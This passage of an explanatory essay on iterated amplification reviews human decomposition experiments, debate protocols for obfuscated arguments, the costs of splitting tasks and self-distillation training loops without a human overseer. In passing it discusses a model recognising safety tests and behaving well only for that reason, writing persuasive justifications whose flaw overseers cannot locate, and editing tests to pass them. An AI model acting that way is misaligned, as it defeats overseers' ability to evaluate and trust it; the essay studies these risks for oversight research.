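Supporters of the method also had in mind much larger trees, with software doing some of the splitting and reusing strategies that had worked. They never expected a small group to solve the hardest exercises in a textbook it hadn't read. Relay's poor results are therefore less damaging, but for the same reason no affordable experiment with people could confirm the strong version.

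Nguyen suggests that some tasks, possibly including finding a mathematical proof or writing a poem, might always require one mind to go through all the relevant information. AI systems now find proofs of famous open problems, but this doesn't settle whether a tree of people could have found them, because a single model can consider far more of a problem at once than a person with ten minutes.

### What organisations show

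Christiano and colleagues counted human organisations as evidence for their key assumption, because organisations often do better than individuals. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. A hundred people get more done in a month than one person, since they put in a hundred times the hours. Amplification depends on whether a group can get more done than one person when no member does a large share of the thinking, and Wentworth considers companies good evidence that people are bad at this.

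He accepts that some problems split well, and gives assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. But he argues that people struggle to find a good way to split a problem nobody has split before, and that a method for aligning AI would have to split a great many such problems. A single problem that people can't divide without missing something crucial could ruin the result. In the 85-node tree used earlier, people split 21 questions and answer 64 directly. If 1% of questions resist splitting, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the 21 will. With 1,000 questions to split, it is practically certain that at least one will.

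Critics pointed to start-ups, whose value tends to rise with the number of employees. Wentworth thinks this is more because success leads to hiring than the reverse. A stronger objection was that economists attribute much of the waste in organisations to employees pursuing their own interests, which the copies in HCH would have no reason to do.

Wentworth answered that much of the difficulty comes from passing on information. The start-ups he had worked at, with about 20 people mostly on the same side, still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He also said a large tree could go wrong even if everyone in it meant well. Someone far down might ignore the assigned question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive, people at each level pass it up whether or not it is true. In a huge tree, the messages that reach the top are the most persuasive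 of a very large number.

One suggestion was to have 90% or even 99% of the tree's members work on organisation, designing procedures and checking each other. HCH could do this because its labour is free, but it would be expensive for a developer who pays an expert $250 per node. If only a tenth of the nodes did the actual work, the 85-node tree would grow to 850 nodes and its price would rise from $21,250 to $212,500.

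The comparison with companies is mainly evidence against the strong version. A firm that loses half its time to meetings can still outperform any one of its employees, and X needs only that kind of advantage for a single round of training.

### Judging one step of an argument

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only one piece of it. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, for instance that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim, true or not, with subclaims and quotations from the review. Another expert chose quotations that counted against it.

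The judges never saw the review. Some read the main claim and its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others read one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and the system accepted the main claim only if every step passed. For comparison, other judges saw the main claim with quotations but no subclaims, or the main claim alone.

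| What the judges had | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges did better with subclaims than with the claim alone, but even these modest figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the passing marks after seeing the data. It chose them separately for each row, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping false ones rare. Under three other settings, accuracy with subclaims was between 55% and 67%, while rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some good arguments from bad ones but was "brittle", because judges disagreed so much about the same step.

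The results also don't show that subclaims added anything to quotations, though using them raised the number of judgments needed per claim from about 7 to about 32. Some judges in the subclaim group had seen slightly more text, which should have helped them.

To study the mistakes, Ought set a single passing mark and looked at the 9 false claims that passed and the 12 true ones that failed. In 8 of the 9, judges hadn't noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but the excitement was actually about its artistic treatment of history. The expert arguing against the claim could only quote the review, and a quotation can't show that evidence is missing.

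Half of the true claims that failed had indirect evidence. For example, a reviewer might convey that a film is good through a long, sympathetic description of its scenes, without ever saying so. In other cases, a short quotation was misleading on its own. One reviewer called some activists "kids" and "brats", which suggested they were in high school, but the signs that they were older were scattered through the text. The book-summary project lost context in a similar way.

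Ought proposed larger trees with simpler steps and arguments on both sides, and hoped that five levels would eventually work better than two. But if a claim is accepted only when every step passes, larger trees also give judges more chances to reject a true claim. Suppose judges correctly pass each sound step 90% of the time, independently. They would then accept a true claim with four steps 66% of the time, and one with 85 steps almost never. To accept nine in ten true claims with 85 steps, they would have to pass each sound step about 99.9% of the time.

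Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, knew what the experiment was for, and had instructions to choose claims that suited two levels of support. The experiment might well have gone worse with claims that someone else had chosen. On the other hand, film reviews are full of irony and opinion, and Ought suggested that it might have been wiser to start with arguments about arithmetic.

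### Wrong arguments with no step to blame

A careful enough judge could have found the gap in the argument about the Chinese ban. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a harder case from their work on debate and called it the problem of obfuscated arguments. A debater supports a false conclusion with a long argument in which every step looks right. At least one step must be wrong, but neither debater knows which, and finding it may take far more computation than writing the argument did.

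Suppose a debater forecasts the tram's passenger numbers in 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent has seen many similar tram lines and is confident that the total is too high, but each step looks 99.9% likely to be right. If the opponent has to name the faulty step, the choice will almost always be a sound one, and the judge will check it and side with the forecast. The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because a sound forecast would also have 1,000 steps, and a dishonest opponent could make the same complaint about it.

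Obfuscated arguments arise when nobody can check every step of the procedure. The 2023 theorem on doubly efficient debate avoids this problem by assuming that the honest debater can carry out the whole procedure.

The 2018 form of amplification is less exposed to the problem because the copies of X are not trained to argue for a side, and nothing in the training pushes X to search for false answers supported by hundreds of plausible subanswers. Such an answer can still arise by accident, and H would be no better able than a debate opponent to tell which subanswer to recheck.

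That changes if X is trained for the team's approval. If a more convincing plan earns a higher score, X has the same incentive as a debater, and it may learn to write long justifications whose flaw the team can't locate. The team faces the same difficulty when it inspects X for hidden aims, if it has to explain what is wrong with X's reasoning and not just notice that something is wrong. Unlike a debater, H can put the forecast aside and, if the question allows it, work out the number another way, for example from ridership on similar lines in other cities.

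In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover must then choose a subclaim whose probability it disputes and say whether the right value is higher or lower, and the debate continues from there.

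In the tram example, the estimator could give every step 99.9%. If errors in the steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are right is only 37%, so the argument gives the forecast little support. To do better, the prover would have to show that some of these probabilities are too low, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the error is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much.

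The condition also excludes some honest arguments. A correct forecast that needs all 1,000 steps would also come out at 37%. Its prover would have to find a more robust argument, perhaps by combining several independent forecasts that each hold up despite a few errors. The protocol therefore removes the need to find the flaw, but it must still be possible to split the task in the right way.

Iterated amplification could use part of this idea by having H ask copies of X how confident they are and pass the probabilities up along with the answers. The 2018 design passes up only the answers. H would then have to know whether errors in different subanswers are independent, which is often hard to tell.

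### Repairing a split when the answers are known

Developers can sometimes improve a poor split by looking at where it fails. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe how Ought did this with a language model that answered questions about scientific papers. The developers wrote a program that broke each question into several calls to the model. They ran it on papers for which they knew the right answers and searched the record of each failed run for the call that had gone wrong. Then they changed that step by splitting it further, giving it more text or showing the model examples, and ran the program again.

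| Task | Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a medical trial | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Describe how well participants kept to a treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

These gains are good evidence for the weak version, on tasks that researchers face. Most came from giving the model the right text. The original program picked one paragraph and answered from it. On the treatment question, it wrongly reported 51 times that the paper gave no information, and each time it had picked a paragraph that didn't contain the answer. A program that checked every paragraph and kept several did better, reaching 61%.

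The rest of the gain on that task came from examples written by experts, which showed the model how much detail a good answer has and raised accuracy from 61% to 70%. Accuracy on the language-processing questions also rose in two steps, from 38% to 55% with better choice of paragraphs and then to 69% with examples. Experts had to spend time writing these examples, much as they do for demonstrations in ordinary training.

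Adding steps didn't always help. When Reppert and colleagues added a step that reviewed the chosen paragraphs together and discarded the unnecessary ones, accuracy on the treatment question fell from 61% to 54%. They also wrote a program to decide whether a trial had used a placebo at all. Half of it copied how they read such papers themselves, by listing the groups of patients and checking whether one received a placebo. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, but nearly all of that improvement came from the other half, which applied the question to each paragraph in turn. A keyword search scored 94%.

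Correct answers to the subquestions also don't guarantee a correct final answer. Reppert and colleagues cite a finding by Ofir Press and colleagues that language models of the time got about 40% of questions wrong even when they had answered all the subquestions correctly. Newer models probably combine answers much better. In amplification, the person (H) or the predictor (H') combines the answers, so either could make the same mistake.

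This way of repairing splits depends on knowing the right answers, so nobody could use it to find the failed step in a transit plan, which has no answer key. H could still practise on questions with known answers and use the same strategy on the others. The program that worked best on medical trials also worked best on language-processing papers, which gives this idea some support. However, both tasks consist of finding information in a paper, so the strategy only had to transfer between similar tasks.

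### Parts that are still hard to judge

Splitting a task is supposed to produce questions that are easier to judge than the original, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that in some kinds of work it may not. They consider plans to let AI agents do research on aligning later AI systems. This research should produce an estimate of how likely the next system is to pursue a hidden aim. Reaching that estimate involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which people tend to repeat the same kinds of mistake.

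Deciding what a safety test shows is one example of a task that is hard to break into parts people can judge. Developers can't safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to do serious damage, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. A human supervisor could split off the question of whether the model passed an honesty test, which anyone could answer. But people would still disagree just as much about how well the result predicts the model's behavior in situations unlike the test.

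Combining the evidence is also hard. Suppose each of five tests would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if there is a 10% chance that the model recognises all five as tests and behaves well for that reason, they all miss it at least one time in ten. People could judge each test perfectly and still underestimate the chance that all five miss by a factor of about 300. H could add a subquestion about what the tests have in common, but that is also a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues point out that using copies of one model makes this harder, because shared weights and training data give the copies' errors more in common than those of separate human researchers.

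Four researchers, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent debate, conclude that existing methods for splitting up oversight, such as debate and recursive reward modelling, may fail because they lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. The researchers don't measure how often splitting fails, and many fields make progress despite poor individual judgment because later experiments expose the mistakes. Their argument is therefore most convincing for tasks where the first failure would do too much harm for people to rely on learning from it.

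Shi and colleagues measured how splitting tasks affects human judgment, using their collection of oversight tasks. In the version they tested, the model Gemini divided each item into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. A person could change these answers and had to supply the missing ones. Committees of three got 64.5% of items right with this help, compared with 62.5% without it.

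The small gain came from items that Gemini got right by itself, where human accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points. On items Gemini got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People corrected the model on about 13% of all items without the split and about 8% with it. When they had to recognise unsafe plans by an AI agent, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

The model's answers may have mattered more here than splitting the tasks. On one of the eight datasets, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its work. Shi and colleagues also treat the comparison as observational, so it doesn't prove that the help caused the difference. Results varied a good deal between tasks, and accuracy rose by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness.

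In iterated amplification, the human chooses the subquestions but relies on answers from the model they are supposed to improve on. If people accept those answers too readily, splitting a question helps the model where it is already right, but passes its mistakes back into its training data where it is wrong. Training people to doubt particular answers and recheck them would help, but would take more human time per node.

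### The price of a poor split

A valid split can still be expensive. Suppose a question needs 64 hours of thought and a person can handle one hour's worth at a time. If H divides each question into four parts that each take a quarter as long, three rounds of splitting reach one-hour questions, and the complete tree has 85 nodes. If the parts overlap because each needs much of the same background, each might take half as long as the question it came from. Reaching one-hour questions then takes six rounds, and the tree has 5,461 nodes. At $250 a node, this raises the price of a complete tree from $21,250 to about $1.37 million.

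Amplification makes this much less of a problem, because people don't work through complete trees. If they handle 4,000 nodes at each level to teach X, the good split costs $4 million for four levels and the poor one $7 million for seven. A developer might accept the extra cost, but the loss of accuracy is harder to accept. If X adds a copying error of 0.1% at every level and any wrong subanswer spoils the result, answers at the top are right 92% of the time with the good split and 0.4% of the time with the poor one. Checking subanswers along the way could prevent much of this loss, but the checks add nodes.

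The price of a node also depends on who can judge it. In the best case, splitting turns expert questions into simple ones, so attorneys handle only the 21 nodes where questions are split and other people answer the 64 leaves for $5 each. A complete tree then costs $5,570. If the leaves still need an expert's judgment, as Bowkis and colleagues expect for some research, the price returns to $21,250. And if experts disagree about single steps as much as Ought's judges did, one opinion per node won't be enough. Ought collected an average of 7.5 judgments per step in its larger trees. At $250 a judgment, that many for each of the 85 nodes would cost about $159,000.

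## Amplification with no person in the loop

At $250 a node, a developer has good reason to ask whether iterated amplification needs the person, H. Since 2025, people have also used the name for training loops that don't involve a person. In these loops, a language model spends extra computation on a problem, which often leads to a better answer, and is then trained to produce such answers more readily. The loops alternate between amplification and distillation, as in the 2018 proposal, but no person splits the questions or combines the answers.

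### One round of the loop

Suppose the task is a competition mathematics problem with a known answer. One round might go as follows:

1. The model writes eight attempts, each with several pages of reasoning before the final answer.
2. A program compares the final answers with the answer key and finds that three are right.
3. Training makes the three right attempts more likely and the five wrong ones less likely.
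4. The improved model attempts the next problems, so its search for answers starts from a better place.

A common method for the third step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In its simplest form, each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward of its group. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average here is 3/8, so each right attempt scores +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, point out two weaknesses. Every word of an attempt gets the same score, so the sensible steps in a failed attempt score the same as its mistakes. And if all eight attempts fail, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing.

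In other versions, the model imitates only the correct attempts, or learns to give their final answers without the reasoning. All of these methods resemble expert iteration, but they use the model's own reasoning where AlphaGo Zero used tree search.

### What picks out the better answers

An answer key or a software test brings in information from outside the model. Without one, developers can train the model on whichever answer it gives most often. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of choosing the tram over the bus lanes on each of 15 independent attempts. The majority will then favour the tram 79% of the time. If the model learns to match the majority perfectly and developers repeat the process, the figure rises to 99.4%. The same process would take a model that started at 40% down to 0.6%.

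Two rounds turn a slight preference into near certainty, without anyone learning anything new about the tram or deciding what the city needs. On factual yes-or-no questions, voting makes the model more accurate where it is already right more than half the time and less accurate where it is usually wrong.

When a question has no answer key, a judge model can provide AI feedback by scoring answers in place of human labellers, but its preferences then become the standard. Additional feedback, such as an error message or a written criticism, can show the model that made the attempt where it went wrong as well as whether it failed.

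### How far the loop might climb

Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers what would happen if developers ran such a loop many times on a language model. They could start with GPT-4o, for example, let it reason at length, train a second model to give the resulting answers without the reasoning, and repeat. Each new model would be more capable without costing more to use. A round might take much less time than training a new base model. Ord describes this as arguably a form of recursive self-improvement, and one that could raise a model's general intelligence instead of a single skill.

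His proof of concept is AlphaGo Zero, which played 25,000 games against itself in each round. Within three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds. Its Elo rating was then 5,185 with search and 3,055 using the network alone, compared with a little over 3,000 for the best human players.

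That last gap shows that distillation had stalled while amplification still worked. Under the Elo formula, the network alone would win only about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. Search still improved play enormously, but the network could no longer get much better at predicting the search's results.

Ord thinks a loop for language models could stall in the same way, or need a rapidly growing model to absorb each round. It might also need too many rounds, the rounds might take too long, or the engineering could take years. The loop might work only in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. For essays, he suggests generating many, editing them several times and keeping the best, but someone or something would have to judge which are best.

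At least in programming, the gains haven't run out quickly. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes further reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, which its developer had already trained extensively for coding with the same method. Its score rose from 44.2% to 50.0% on one set of programming tasks and from 21.5% to 27.3% on a harder one. But this was only one more stage of training, far fewer than the thousand-odd rounds of AlphaGo Zero.

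### Deep Cogito's models

Deep Cogito, a start-up that two former Google employees founded in 2024, calls its training method "iterated distillation and amplification". *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes amplification as using more computation to reach a better answer, with techniques similar to step-by-step reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses. Distillation then trains the model's weights on the result. A small team used this method to produce five models in about 75 days, starting from Llama and Qwen models that other companies had pretrained.

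Deep Cogito wants to remove a limit on current training. A small model that learns from a larger one can't easily surpass it, and the largest models depend on data that people have selected. The company calls its method an alignment strategy whose results aren't limited by the overseer's intelligence. Christiano also wanted to exceed the overseer's ability, but he planned to build on the overseer's judgments in every round.

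Deep Cogito released four more models in July 2025. It trained three of them mainly to answer well without reasoning first, according to its *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025). For the largest, with 671 billion parameters, the company also gave feedback on the reasoning itself, to discourage the model from wandering towards an answer. The company reports that this model matches the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 with reasoning chains 60% shorter. It released an updated version, v2.1, in November 2025, which was still its newest model in late August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026).

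Deep Cogito says it spent less than $3.5 million on all eight model sizes, including more than a thousand training experiments. At $250 a node, $3.5 million would buy 14,000 of H's nodes, fewer than the 20,000 assumed earlier for training the human predictor, H'. But Deep Cogito started from models that other companies had already paid to pretrain. The total includes "synthetic and human data generation", so people contributed, though the company doesn't say how much or what they did.

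Other gaps in Deep Cogito's account make its method hard to assess. The European Open Source AI Index's entry *Cogito* (2026) records that anyone can download the weights of v2.1, but lists no training code, no sources for the company's training data and no scientific paper. When Deep Cogito announced the first two generations, it didn't explain how the method picks out the better answers, although it said it used the method in all domains, including those without checkable answers. It also didn't say how many rounds each model went through or what each round added. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether repeated rounds made the models better or most of the improvement came from one round.

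### A model that learns from hindsight

Published research on self-distillation gives a clearer view of what such loops can do. Teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher also sees something extra, such as an error message or a correct solution. In the method that Hübotter and colleagues call SDPO, the model writes a program and a computer runs it. The model then rereads its attempt together with the feedback and assigns a new probability to each word fragment. Training moves the student towards these revised probabilities. The credit for each fragment is

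log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

In one of their examples, the task is to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes a range that ends at n + 1, which in Python includes n, and the feedback is to leave n out. If the probability of "+ 1" then falls from 80% to 10%, its credit is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, while most of the program has a credit near zero. GRPO would have penalised every part of the program equally.

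On 131 programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The teacher and student shared weights, so they improved together. By the end, the student had surpassed the initial teacher, which looks like the climb Ord described.

However, the student trained on the same problems that later measured its progress. Only some of the software tests were new. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with half of the problems held back, and compared accuracy on those problems before and after training:

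| Model | Change with GRPO | Change with SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

SDPO had mostly taught the models to solve the problems they practised on. In a related test, training Qwen3-8B with SDPO on one science subject lowered its average accuracy in other areas by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly. So far, GRPO's simple pass-or-fail signal has worked better on new problems, but these are small models. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage grew with model size, so larger models might do better with it.

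In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model in a loop where each updated version becomes both student and teacher. The student sees a mathematics problem, and the teacher also sees a verified solution. The model also rewrites its answers to shorten them, and training keeps only the rewrites that are shorter and reach the right result. After training on 14,717 problems, Qwen3-8B went from 19.5% to 66.0% on four mathematics competitions. With a fixed teacher, it reached only 41.0%.

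Most of this gain probably came from longer reasoning, not new ability. Qwen3-8B has a quick mode and a "thinking" mode, and all these scores come from the quick one. In thinking mode, the untrained model already scored 62.1%, with answers about as long as the trained model's. Training lengthened the quick mode's answers from about 3,900 tokens to 17,600, whereas distillation in Christiano's sense should make slow answers fast. A test on another model, Gemma-4-12B, is more encouraging, because accuracy rose from 56.2% to 63.6% with almost no change in answer length.

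### Four differences from the 2018 proposal

| | 2018 proposal | Loops without H |
|---|---|---|
| Who decomposes | H, and later H' imitating H | The model, if it splits the problem at all |
| Where the standard of a good answer comes from | H's subquestions and the weight H gives each answer | A test, answer key, vote, judge model or added feedback |
| What limits the data | Human steps for training H' | Computation and the supply of suitable tasks |
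| What a person can inspect | Subquestions, subanswers and H's decisions | The model's reasoning and the score it received |

Leaving decomposition to the model avoids many of the problems H faces. A model can consider pages 12 and 80 of a design document together, without anyone having to think of a question that connects them. But H splits a task partly so that each piece is small enough for a person to judge, and nothing requires a model reasoning on its own to do the same.

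Without a person in the loop, the standard for correct reasoning has to come from somewhere else. Even *RISE* (2026), which builds its teacher by pushing the model's weights further in the direction they have been moving, uses outcome rewards to keep that direction tied to correct reasoning.

People still have to supply problems with verified solutions or write tests, though a model can reuse them many times. Ornith (2026), the developer of an open model family, has automated part of this work with its Ornith-1.5 models, which propose new tasks, generate the supporting structure for each one and then attempt them. The developer still needs tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard.

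Loops with and without H are harder to compare on ease of inspection. In the 2018 design, X gives answers without showing any steps, but a person can read the transcripts it learned from and see which subanswer led to a mistake. Loops without H can also leave a readable record if the developer keeps the model's reasoning, but self-distillation can change that reasoning in ways that checking the final answer would not reveal.

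Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a model solve 100 mathematics problems with and without seeing a full solution. The model used words such as "wait" and "perhaps" about 183 times per answer without the solution and 9 times with it. They then trained one copy of the model on 800 correct answers written without the solution and another on 800 correct answers written with it. On a competition where the original model scored 54.8%, the first copy scored 51.0% and the second scored 20.2%. The answers written with the solution were confident because the model could see the solution, and the second copy imitated that confidence without having a solution.

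An answer key would have passed every example in both sets. The guided answers also contained few expressions of doubt to show a human reader which steps needed checking. But shorter reasoning isn't always worse. In a chemistry example from Hübotter and colleagues, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, repeated one calculation four times and got the answer wrong. The SDPO model reached the right answer in 764 tokens, which a person could read in a few minutes.

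Ord warns that a company could run many rounds of amplification internally and greatly improve its best model before the public or regulators knew. He notes that the EU's AI Act requires oversight of a powerful model only once the company deploys it. He therefore favours requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans to increase them.

### What the developer gives up

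Without the human steps, human labour no longer limits the data, but the human judgment that defined the goal is also gone. In the 2018 design, X learns that a good transit plan protects the shops along the route because H asks about them. Without H, that criterion has to come from the test, the judge model or whatever the model has already learned.

Defenders of these loops can reply that checkable tasks need no such judgment. σ¹³(1) is 5 no matter who splits the question, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether a person planned its steps. Christiano and colleagues accepted this in 2018, when they wrote that an outside measure of success would let an AI search for its own way of splitting a task. Human steps could even make the results worse, since people choose poor splits and accept wrong subanswers. The model also starts with some idea of what people want, because it has learned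 from an enormous amount of human writing. Christiano had suggested that a model with nearly the right aims could become more capable by thinking for longer, without changing those aims.

That suggestion applies to longer thinking, but these loops also select answers. If training rewards whatever passes a test, it favours every way of passing, including editing the test. The safety argument for iterated amplification also depends on H being trustworthy. A loop without H has to start with a trustworthy model, which is what the method was supposed to produce.

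The reply is therefore convincing for a formal proof, where the only goal is to pass the check. It is weaker for a program, because tests cover only some of what users need. It doesn't work for the choice between the tram and the bus lanes, because a vote would only strengthen the model's first preference and a judge model would apply its own preferences.

Developers can use human supervision for only part of a project. Suppose 70 of the 85 nodes in a transit question have a reliable check, such as adding up costs or calculating travel times from a timetable. A model could learn those without H, and H would handle the other 15 for $3,750 instead of $21,250. Somebody would still have to decide which nodes belong in which group, and a node such as a construction estimate can look more checkable than it is. A model could predict the price of the line perfectly and still leave out what two years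 of roadworks would cost the shops.
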